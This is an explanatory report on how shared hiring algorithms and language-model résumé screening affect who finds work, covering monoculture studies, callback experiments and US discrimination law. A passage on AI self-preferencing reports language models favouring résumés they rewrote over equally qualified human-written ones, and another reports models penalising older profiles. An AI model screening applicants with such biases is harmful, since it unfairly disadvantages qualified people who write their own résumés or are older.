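Sharing an algorithm can hurt employers too, even if it is more accurate than any of their recruiters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool. Each employer uses either its own recruiter's ranking or a shared algorithm's ranking, and hires the highest-ranked person still available.

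Suppose the pool contains one outstanding applicant and many ordinary ones. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. Each recruiter ranks her first only 50% of the time, but the recruiters make unrelated mistakes. These are the chances that each employer hires her, averaged over going first and going second, and ignoring the rare cases where a recruiter's second choice moves up:

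| Employer A uses | Employer B uses | A hires her | B hires her | Either hires her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 36% | 36% | 72% |

Employer A does better with the algorithm whatever B does. If B relies on a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises A's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant from 37.5% to 45%. If B uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 35% to 36%. B faces the same choice, so both adopt the algorithm, and each ends up with a 36% chance instead of the 37.5% it had when both used recruiters. Two recruiters gave the outstanding applicant two separate chances to come first, but with a shared ranking the second employer takes the next name on the same list.

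Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated small losses when employers share an algorithm. In one example with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less. In another, with three employers and four candidates, each employer's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

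Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if employers choose their own sources of advice, the best achievable total value of their hires is at most twice what they actually get. In the table the ratio is only 80/72, or 1.11. But the proof assumes that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Software that regularly ranked strong returning parents below weaker applicants would violate that assumption, and the possible loss grows with the size of the violation.

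### The same problem in a large market

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the argument to many employers. In its model, each applicant has a true value, but employers see only that value plus a random error. The error is the same for every employer if they share an algorithm, and separate for each if they evaluate applicants independently. Employers make offers to everyone whose observed value is above a cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best.

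One of their simulations has 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors from −0.5 to 0.5. With a shared score, the cut-off that fills the jobs is 0.5, which leads to a simple result:

chance of a job = chance that (value + error) exceeds 0.5 = value

With a shared system, an applicant with a true value of 0.9 therefore has a 90% chance of a job, and one with a value of 0.1 has a 10% chance. If many employers judge independently, those chances approach 100% and 0%. A strong applicant needs only one employer to score her highly, and the cut-off rises because most applicants get a lucky score somewhere. This result holds only if very large errors are rare.

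Exactly 500 people get jobs whether employers share a screening score or judge applicants independently. With a shared score, applicants who pass get offers from every employer and can choose the one they prefer, while those who fail gain nothing by applying elsewhere. When employers judge independently, sending more applications improves a person's chances, which favours people with the time and money to do so.

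When employers use the same screening software instead of judging applicants independently, someone with an unusual career is worse off if she is a strong candidate whom the software underrates, and better off if it overrates her.

### What the pymetrics records show

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to follow real applicants across employers that used algorithms from the same vendor, pymetrics. This is the Stanford research on 4 million applications that found racial disparities at individual positions. Its records cover 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

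The pymetrics models score how applicants play 12 or 16 online games, not their résumés. The games are designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score at least 0.5 out of 1. Because the games don't record job titles or dates, the study can't show how software treats a career gap.

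On average, the models declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers counted these applications as rejected because each position drew about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to read them all. The researchers couldn't observe the employers' final decisions.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten, or about 21 of 522 people. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. For every number of applications, more people were rejected from all their positions than this baseline predicted.

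Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect many applications. In addition, 42 models served more than one company. But few applicants encountered the same model at two employers, so most of the excess must come from different models scoring the same gameplay similarly.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed the 83,000 fictitious applications that another team had sent to 108 large US firms. They treated applications that shared a name and other key traits as coming from one person.

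| Applications per person | Rejected by all, pymetrics | Rejected by all, 108 firms | Expected at the 108 firms if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

For the 108 firms, the results did not differ significantly from what independent decisions would produce, regardless of the number of applications. Systemic rejection at four applications was much more common among these firms than at pymetrics, because a callback is harder to get than a recommendation. Pymetrics stands out because its rates exceed chance by so much. The researchers suggest that this excess may be distinctive to centralised screening by one vendor.

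The comparison is weaker than it looks because the team behind the fictitious applications made them about equally appealing, leaving few weak candidates for every firm to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten employers with nothing in common can all reject a weak one. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. A better comparison would track the same real applicants across employers with unrelated screening systems.

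To test whether the rejected applicants could have succeeded by applying more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every kind of job, so the researchers next limited each person to models that had assessed applicants with overlapping choices. In this simulation, it took assessment by 25 randomly chosen models to bring the systemic rejection rate below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter considers, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

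### Different language models, similar choices

Employers that buy from different vendors may still reject the same applicants. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. They then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview, compared with 75% if they all used the same model. When each employer picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got no interview.

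Some of the models' agreement is legitimate, because some résumés didn't fit the job. But their errors were also correlated, even between models from different companies, and especially among the more accurate models. The researchers measured errors against their own ratings of the résumés, so if a rating was wrong, all the models would appear to share a mistake.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where such agreement comes from. They compared two versions of each of ten open models from companies including Google, Nvidia and Alibaba: a base version, which has only learned to predict text, and a post-trained version, which developers have also taught to follow instructions and give better answers.

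In each test, the researchers gave a model a vacancy and two invented profiles, and asked it which candidate to call back. The profiles listed details such as job titles, skills and degree subjects, but weren't full résumés. The researchers made eight versions of one profile, varying the race and sex suggested by the name and the age suggested by the graduation year. They counted a profile as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose it less than half the time.

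A candidate counts as excluded here if nearly all ten models preferred the other candidate in one particular comparison, which is much milder than failing to get any job. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate would have been about 1% (11/1,024) if each model had chosen between the two candidates at random, and about 50% if all ten had always agreed, since one of the two has to lose.

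Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models' general preferences by 0.38, but raised the correlation between their demographic biases by only 0.09. The models had become better at matching candidates to vacancies, so they rejected the same person more often.

Age accounted for most of the difference between groups. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older profiles and 14.5% for the younger ones. Eight of the ten models moved against older candidates, and the average shift was 3.6 percentage points. This appears to conflict with the July 2026 audit, in which current models modestly favoured older applicants, but the older applicants in that audit also had more experience. Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation year, so a 50-year-old listed no more experience than a 30-year-old.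 The experiment can't separate the effect of age from that of the missing years, and the models may have been penalising both, which would also hurt applicants with career gaps.

### Does sharing leave more people without jobs?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that when employers share a screening system, no more applicants are left without work, provided the number of jobs stays the same. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not employers share a ranking, although sharing changes which ten. A rejection by one employer doesn't guarantee rejection by the rest, because once the first employer hires its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of everyone else's list. Raghavan also co-wrote a 2021 paper on how sharing can hurt employers.

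The exclusion figures from pymetrics and the language-model experiments count people who fall below a fixed cut-off, so they shouldn't be read as unemployment rates. An employer with vacancies can lower the cut-off if too few applicants pass. Hedden and Raghavan accept that independent screening would lead to more people being hired if the cut-off never moved, but point out that this assumes employers would create extra jobs. They also acknowledge that a shared ranking could cause congestion, with employers competing for the same few candidates and some searches failing.

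The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both Bommasani papers, argues that applicants have had a chance at the job only if the software passes them on to a person. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a recruiter's attention is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. That reply seems to overlook people with unusual careers. A recruiter's phone call may be their first chance to explain a gap or a military job title, and the explanation could change who gets hired.

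Whether it is worse for a whole group when employers share one algorithm than when they use a mix depends on the algorithms available. If every algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is certain to exclude the group it ranks lowest, while a mix might let some of that group's members through. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, but a mix occasionally could by chance.

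A shared screening system may stop employers from learning about people it underrates, which Hedden and Raghavan find the most compelling objection to such systems. In their simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, employers with independent information made better hires than employers sharing one equally informed algorithm, and their choices revealed more about which candidates were good. Employers made the best hires when they shared an algorithm that pooled all their information, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is practical.

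### A gap filter copied across employers

No known study measures what happens when many employers use the same gap filter, so the effects have to be inferred. Employers can apply the same filter without sharing a vendor. Ten employers with ten different products will all reject an applicant with a gap longer than six months if each sets that limit and the software reads her dates correctly.

For an applicant with a career gap, the effect depends on how common gap filters are among the employers she applies to. The 2020 executive survey implied that roughly 28% of employers use one. If those employers were spread at random, her chance of meeting a filter at every one of ten employers would be about three in a million (0.28¹⁰). She would need about 14 applications to get ten past the filters, which would slow her search but not shut her out. If 90% of employers in her field used a filter,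 the chance of being filtered out by all ten would be 35%. Nobody has measured whether gap filters cluster by occupation or region.

The argument about fixed jobs also applies only partly to a filter. Suppose 100 equally able people are looking for work and 20 have career gaps. The table compares a market in which employers ignore gaps with one in which every employer filters on them.

| Jobs available | Jobless if employers ignore gaps | Jobless if all employers filter | Jobs left empty by the filter |
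|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 with gaps, 16 without | 20 with gaps, 0 without | 0 |
| 90 | 2 with gaps, 8 without | 20 with gaps, 0 without | 10 |

Suppose 20 of 100 job seekers have career gaps and every employer's filter rejects applicants with gaps. With 80 jobs, 20 people would be unemployed even without the filter, but with it, all 20 are people with gaps. With 90 jobs, the filter doubles the number unemployed from 10 to 20, because only 80 applicants pass. If employers used a ranking that only deducted points for gaps, they would reach these people once the others had jobs, but a filter keeps rejecting them unless someone changes the setting.

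Competition could undo some of this exclusion. An employer that dropped its filter could choose from capable people whom its rivals ignore. But it would first have to suspect that they were capable, and when every employer filters them out, none sees evidence of their ability.

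## Does automated screening change who finds work and how soon?

Automated screening probably does change who finds work and how soon, but none of the studies described here measures its causal effect on employment or wages, either for caregivers, veterans and career changers or for applicants in general. Economists have instead studied how employers treat time out of work, mostly with data from before language models. Their results suggest that penalising gaps affects who gets a job more than how many people have one. It can also make the search much longer for people already struggling to find work.

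### Why long searches get longer

Suppose someone has a 20% chance of finding a job each month. The search then lasts five months on average (1 / 0.20). After six months, about a quarter of these people are still looking (0.8⁶ = 0.26). They can expect to search for another five months if their monthly chance stays at 20%, or another ten if it halves to 10%. Across everyone who started, that drop raises the average search only from 5 months to 6.3, but it doubles the share still looking after a year from 7% to 14%.

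Economists use the term "duration dependence" for a fall in a person's chance of finding work caused by the time they have already spent out of work. A group's average job-finding rate can also fall when nobody's own chances have changed. If half of a group have a 30% chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 10% chance, the average starts at 20%. People with better chances tend to find jobs sooner, so after six months the average among those still looking is 14%. This is called dynamic selection, and it would still happen if employers ignored gaps.

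### Employers who rank by time out of work

Blanchard and Diamond (1994), in *Ranking, Unemployment Duration, and Wages*, modeled a labor market in which employers with several applicants always hire the one who has been jobless for the shortest time. An employer with only one applicant hires that person. All workers in the model are equally capable, and each has at most one application pending, sent to a vacancy picked at random.

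If vacancies receive r applications on average, the share that get at least one, and so get filled, is:

share filled = 1 − e^(−r)

The applicant who has been out of work longest gets the job only if nobody else applies for it, which has a probability of e^(−r). An earlier draft, Blanchard and Diamond (1990), gives examples of a market with few applicants and a market with many. They imply these chances that an application succeeds:

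| Applications per vacancy | Vacancies filled | Any applicant, if employers choose at random | Newest jobseeker, if employers rank | Longest-unemployed jobseeker, if employers rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 39% | 100% | 10% |

Ranking applicants hardly matters when they are scarce, but when they are plentiful it cuts the longest-unemployed person's chance of finding work from 39% to 10%. Ranking doesn't change the number of vacancies filled, so it makes some people's searches longer and others' shorter.

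The model covers software that ranks people with gaps lower, but not gap filters, which would reject the longest-unemployed person even if nobody else applied.

Ranking also affects pay in the model. Wages depend on how quickly current employees could find another job if they lost theirs, and employers rank people who have just lost a job ahead of those who have been out of work longer. The long-term unemployed therefore do little to hold wages down.

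Employers can sort applicants this way without software. The 1990 draft cites studies from the 1980s in which many American and British employers drew up a short list using a simple criterion, such as time since the last job. Software makes the same sorting cheaper and more consistent.

### Do callbacks fall with time out of work?

In the best-known test, *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent 12,054 fictitious résumés to about 3,000 sales, customer-service and office vacancies in 100 US cities. A quarter of the applicants had a job, and the rest had been unemployed for a randomly chosen 1 to 36 months. The callback rate fell from about 7% after one month out of work to 4% after eight, then stayed roughly level.

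The résumés gave no reason for the gap. Kroft and colleagues had collected real résumés from job boards and found that about 95% of those from unemployed people also gave no reason, but three-quarters listed the month and year the person last worked. Software that reads dates could therefore measure most of these gaps without any information about their cause.

Callbacks fell more steeply in cities where jobs were easy to find. The ranking model predicts the opposite, because a long-term unemployed applicant faces fewer rivals there. Kroft and colleagues think employers take a long gap as a sign that others have already turned the applicant down. They think this sign is stronger when jobs are plentiful. Gap filters alone don't easily explain the pattern either. If employers in every city were equally likely to use a fixed limit, callbacks should have fallen by about the same proportion everywhere.

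Eriksson and Rooth (2014), in *Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?*, found that Swedish employers called back fewer applicants for low- and medium-skill jobs if they had been out of work for at least the past nine months. Long spells of unemployment earlier in their careers made no difference, presumably because later work had reassured employers. A résumé filter that checks for gaps between all consecutive jobs would reject people for past absences that these employers ignored.

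Other American experiments found much weaker effects. *Factors determining callbacks to job applications by the unemployed*, by Farber, Silverman and Von Wachter, found no relationship between callbacks and time out of work for experienced, college-educated women seeking office jobs. Their applicants were 35 to 58, while Kroft's were 21 to 33, so age might explain the difference. An older applicant's long work record might make a recent gap less important.

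Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2018), in *Whom Do Employers Want?*, tested that explanation by sending new applications in 2017 from women aged 22 to 61. Callback rates didn't vary with time out of work up to 24 weeks, but fell from 11.6% at 24 weeks to 9.1% after a year. The pattern was similar at every age, so age doesn't explain the disagreement. The state of the economy doesn't seem to explain it either. Jobs were easier to find in 2017 than during Kroft's experiment, which should have made the penalty larger, based on Kroft's findings.

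In the 2017 experiment, applicants who had taken another job while they searched had callback rates of 10% to 11%, compared with 12.6% for unemployed applicants. In Weisshaar's and Pedulla's experiments, applicants with a suitable full-time job did best. Employers may assume that someone with a job will be harder to recruit, or the type of vacancy may matter. The evidence suggests that a year out of work often reduces callbacks, but the effect of a few months varies from study to study, so the case for a universal six-month limit is weak.

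### Lost interviews and lost jobs

A lost callback affects employment only if it would have led to a job. Jarosch and Pilossoph (2018) argue in *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate* that most callbacks lost because of long gaps wouldn't have. In their model, employers can't judge an applicant's ability from a résumé, but a costly interview reveals it. Able people usually get hired after an interview or two, so those still looking after many months are more likely to have failed several. Employers therefore skip applicants with long gaps, most of whom they wouldn't have hired after an interview.

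Jarosch and Pilossoph fitted the model to US job-finding rates and to the fall in callbacks that Kroft found. They then simulated a market in which employers ignored time out of work. People with medium and long spells got almost twice as many interviews, but their chance of finding a job rose by only 3%, and long-term unemployment fell by less than 8%. In a fuller version, where employers can rank competing applicants and skills can fade during unemployment, the chance of finding a job rose by up to 8% and long-term unemployment fell by around 20%.

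These results depend on employers being very good at choosing whom to skip. If interviews nearly double and hires rise by 3%, the extra interviews must lead to a hire only about 3% as often as ordinary ones. If one in four ordinary interviews leads to a job, fewer than one in a hundred of the extra ones would. But in Cowgill's experiment, 37% of the extra interviewees passed. The experiment wasn't about gaps, and a model had picked these candidates as promising, but it shows that recruiters can turn away many people who would have done well.

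The argument is also less convincing for caregivers. In the model, a long gap counts against an applicant because other employers have probably interviewed and rejected them. A parent who spent two years at home wasn't applying for jobs, so nobody had rejected her, but an employer or program that has only the dates will treat her gap as a series of failed interviews. Jarosch and Pilossoph note that able people who become long-term unemployed lose a lot from the fall in callbacks, even though the average effect is small.

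The effect appears larger in data on real applications than in the model. *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job* (Lalive, Osikominu and colleagues, 2025) uses diaries in which about 15,000 unemployed people in Switzerland recorded more than 600,000 applications in 2012 and 2013. The share of applications that led to an interview halved, from 5% in the first month to 2.5% after a year. But the share of interviews that led to an offer rose from 20% to at least 25%, so offers per application fell by only about a third.

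That rise has two plausible explanations. Lalive and colleagues think the employers still willing to interview people after a year are the less demanding ones. Employers may also hold the long-term unemployed to a higher standard before inviting them, in which case they turn down some applicants who would have been worth interviewing.

### Displacement, poor matches and giving up

Screening can affect the labour market by changing who gets a fixed number of jobs, by putting people in jobs that suit them less well, or by discouraging people from looking for work. The evidence differs for each of these effects.

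If an employer rejects a returning parent and hires someone else, total employment doesn't change. Blanchard and Diamond make this point with a model, and Hedden and Raghavan make it in their argument about shared algorithms. The callback experiments show that many employers prefer applicants without long gaps, but not who got the job or how much of that preference is carried out by software. The rejected parent is still harmed, and a market in which the same people keep losing has more very long job searches.

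An employer loses output when its screening rejects the better candidate. The evidence comes from studies of single employers, such as Cowgill's, and nobody has added up these losses across an economy.

Fofanah (2026), in *The Algorithmic Barrier*, calls the joblessness that results when software misinterprets qualified people "artificial frictional unemployment". Ordinary frictional unemployment exists because workers and employers need time to find each other. Fofanah simulated 1,000 pairs of résumés and jobs, 500 of them with a qualified candidate, and varied the words candidates used for their skills. Keyword screening rejected 239 of the qualified candidates (48%), while a program comparing embeddings rejected 51 (10%).

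The embedding program achieved this by being much more lenient. Based on the published precision figures, it passed about 290 of the 500 unqualified candidates, compared with about 30 for keyword screening. When Fofanah made it strict enough that 81% of the candidates it passed were qualified, it found only 26% of all qualified candidates. Keyword screening found more of them, and 90% of the candidates it passed were qualified. So the simulation shows that vocabulary can keep qualified people out, but not that a newer program solves the problem. Fofanah says the simulation doesn't measure how much real unemployment this causes.

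Fofanah also repeats the claim that automated processes have screened out more than 27 million Americans. But that figure, from *Hidden Workers*, comes from labour-force statistics rather than records of rejections, so it can't measure harm from software. There is no estimate of how many of those 27 million people would be in full-time work if employers had screened by hand.

The Swiss diaries provide the best evidence on whether job seekers give up. The same person sent 11 applications in the first month of unemployment but only 8 per month after a year. Benefit offices required people to keep applying and could cut their payments if they didn't, so people without that pressure may slow down more.

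Lalive and colleagues used a model to divide up the fall in the monthly chance of finding a job, from 7% to 4.5%:

| Source of the fall | Share |
|---|---|
| People search less | 35% |
| Employers make fewer offers | 26% |
| People with better prospects leave first | 39% |

The first two rows are linked. In the model, people send fewer applications because they expect employers to turn them down, so screening that penalises gaps would reduce both applications and offers. On that reading, employers' behaviour matters much more than Jarosch and Pilossoph estimate; they attribute less than 10% of the fall to it. But the Swiss data cover only people drawing unemployment benefits. Many parents returning from years at home wouldn't qualify, and people who stop applying may also drop out of the unemployment figures.

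To isolate the effect of software, researchers would have to compare jobseekers who differ only in whether software screened them, then track their employment. Cowgill's randomized experiment came closest, but it covered only one company, so it couldn't show whether rejected applicants found work elsewhere or what they earned.

### Applications written with AI

Applicants now use AI too, which gives employers more to read. LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications over a year in 2025, according to a news report cited by Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Many people credit AI with much of the increase, but the figure doesn't separate it from other causes. On the freelance site Freelancer.com, employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes of posting a job, the economist Anaïs Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes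 Job Applications?*

Ranking matters more when people send more applications. Blanchard and Diamond assumed that each person makes only one application at a time, and noted that allowing several would make time out of work count for more. If everyone sends twice as many applications, nobody's rank improves, but the lowest-ranked applicants face more competition for each vacancy.

AI has also made a good cover letter less informative. Tailoring a letter to a particular job used to take effort, which able and interested applicants were more willing to make. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com were tailored to the posting. Before language models spread, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved applicants' chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26, on bids between $30 and $250. Afterwards,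 employers cared much less about tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by simulating the earlier market with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and hires per job posted by 1.5%. Total gains to workers and employers fell by only 1%, so most of the effect was a change in who was hired.

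Cui, Dias and Ye used 5.8 million applications to study what happened when the same site introduced an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. They found that the link between a tailored letter and a callback weakened by 52%. The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two apart. Total hiring and wages didn't measurably change, but the data end in September 2023, so they wouldn't show slower effects.

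Employers who screen with a language model may also favour text that a model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. For example, if 10% of the people who wrote their own were shortlisted, 12% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would be.

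The models came from the GPT-4o generation, so current ones may behave differently. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for résumés it had written over those written by other models, which suggests that much of the advantage came from using any AI. Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its choice with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. An applicant with an unusual career could gain from this bias, since a chatbot can turn "issue and turn-in" into "shipping and receiving" in seconds, but one who doesn't use a chatbot may fall further behind.

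### Do employers now rely more on work history?

Cui and colleagues found that on Freelancer.com, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score grew 22% stronger as tailored cover letters lost value. The score summarises past reviews on the site and sets the order in which employers see applications, so part of the increase may come from employers starting at the top of the list when all the letters look good. Either way, established workers gain at the expense of newcomers.

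Work history may be a poor substitute for the lost information. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's reputation and everything else employers could see, apart from the letter and price, together explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

A reputation score on a freelance site isn't the same as a list of jobs and dates, and no study described here tests whether ordinary employers have penalised career gaps more since ChatGPT appeared. But if ordinary employers also stopped believing cover letters, they would be left with dates and job titles. That would be bad for people with unusual careers, because a cover letter is where a returning parent can explain a gap, or a nurse can say why she wants to work with data.

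## What do discrimination law and required audits cover?

In most places an employer can lawfully reject someone for having a career gap. Discrimination law prohibits treating people worse because of certain traits, such as race, sex, age or disability, but it rarely covers time out of work. Someone rejected by a gap filter usually has to argue that the filter in effect discriminates by a protected trait. Required audits offer little help, because the best-known ones, in New York City, check only for differences by race and sex.

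### When a gap filter becomes sex discrimination

The main US law on hiring discrimination, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the law doesn't permit employers to have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers. A language model would raise the same problem if it marked down career breaks only on women's résumés, but not if it treated both sexes alike. In Weisshaar's experiment, employers rejected stay-at-home fathers about as often as stay-at-home mothers.

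The other route is disparate impact, under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court established this in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, also in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both conditions excluded more black applicants than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The law firm Parsons Behle (2026) gives the simpler example of a requirement to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men and so needs a business reason.

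Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a gap filter passes 90% of the men and 70% of the women. The adverse impact ratio is:

0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78

That is just under the four-fifths threshold. The filter rejects 300 women and 100 men, so a woman is three times as likely as a man to be rejected. With this many applicants, the difference can't plausibly be due to chance.

A low ratio is only the start of the legal argument. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out three steps. The applicants must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative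 that does less harm.

The first step is fairly easy because a gap filter is a single rule, provided applicants find out that it exists. For the third step, suppose a 24-month limit would pass 97% of men and 90% of women, a ratio of 0.93. If it also led to equally good hires, the employer would have trouble defending a six-month limit.

The second step is the hardest, and American officials and courts may now disagree about whether the law requires an employer to prove the connection or only to give a plausible reason. No research shows that people with gaps perform worse once hired, so an employer would struggle to meet the first standard but would easily meet the second.

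### Washington's retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they punish employers for unequal results regardless of intent and so push them to hire by race.

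In the office's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A gap filter would almost certainly pass, because the employer could say it wants recent skills. The office also wants applicants to produce specific evidence that an alternative would work equally well. In the example, applicants would need evidence about people hired under a 24-month limit, which the employer may never have collected.

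The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory points out that the opinion doesn't change Title VII or overrule any court, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact suits themselves. But they will have less help from federal investigators, who can demand records showing how a filter affected other applicants. Applicants can't easily get that information on their own.

The four-fifths rule may disappear from federal policy. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four agencies adopted in 1978. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to repeal its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not issued a final rule when National Law Review described the plan. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to stop collecting the workforce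 reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they were never much use for detecting a filter on career gaps.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Employers now have a reason to stop looking for disparities, because an employer that finds one and changes its software to reduce it might be accused of acting because of race.

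### Gaps caused by illness

Disability law offers a more direct argument because it can protect a single applicant without comparing groups. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts selection criteria that screen out a person because of a disability, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The EEOC addressed career gaps in its May 2022 guidance on software and disability, using the example of a chatbot that rejects every applicant who mentions a significant gap in employment. The agency warned that if an applicant had stopped working to have medical treatment, the chatbot could be screening that person out because of the disability. This could happen even if the chatbot had no information about anyone's health and the employer intended no harm.

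The EEOC took that guidance off its website in January 2025, along with its other AI material. The ADA hasn't changed, so an applicant can still make the chatbot argument in court, but can no longer cite the guidance as the agency's current advice.

People who left work to care for someone else have a weaker claim. The ADA bars employers from rejecting a person because of a relative's disability, but only if the employer knows about it. A parent who wrote "caring for my disabled son" on her résumé might have a case against a recruiter who rejected her because of those words, but a filter that uses only employment dates could reject her for the gap without any information about its cause.

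### Service members, carers and the unemployed

The Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act of 1994 bars US employers from refusing to hire someone because of past, present or future military service. A rule that removed current reservists would clearly break it. But an employer violates the act only if service was a motivating factor in the decision, so a supply sergeant who scores badly because the software doesn't recognise "issue and turn-in" would probably lose a claim. The act also doesn't protect military spouses whose career gaps come from moving between bases.

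Some state and local laws explicitly protect caregivers and unemployed people. Illinois added family responsibilities to its list of protected traits in 2025. New York City protects caregivers, and since 2013 it has barred employers from basing hiring decisions on an applicant's unemployment unless they have a substantial job-related reason. Washington, DC has a similar ban, while New Jersey and Oregon mainly forbid job advertisements that tell unemployed people not to apply.

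New York's unemployment rule comes closest to outlawing filters for career gaps, but it covers only people who are out of work, available and looking for a job. That includes a parent applying after four years at home, but not one who has already gone back to work, even if a filter rejects her for the same four-year gap.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case on screening software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruiting software thousands of employers use. HR Dive reports that Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system since 2017 and every employer had rejected him. He inferred that software had made the decisions because the rejections often arrived immediately or in the middle of the night. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability.

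These laws are mainly about employers, so the court had to decide whether an applicant could sue the vendor. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. That July she accepted another theory, that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate-impact claims continue, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

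Her reasoning may not apply to gap filters. She wrote that, on the facts alleged, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" (quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green). A gap filter, however, mechanically applies a criterion the employer set. A vendor might therefore have a good defence to a suit over a gap filter, but a much weaker one over a learned ranking model. If the defence succeeded, applicants would have to sue each employer that switched the filter on.

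In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group suit that people must join individually. Applicants aged 40 and over could join if Workday's AI had allegedly scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. More than 15,000 joined. The approval was preliminary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that a judge examines much more closely whether the members belong together after both sides have exchanged evidence.

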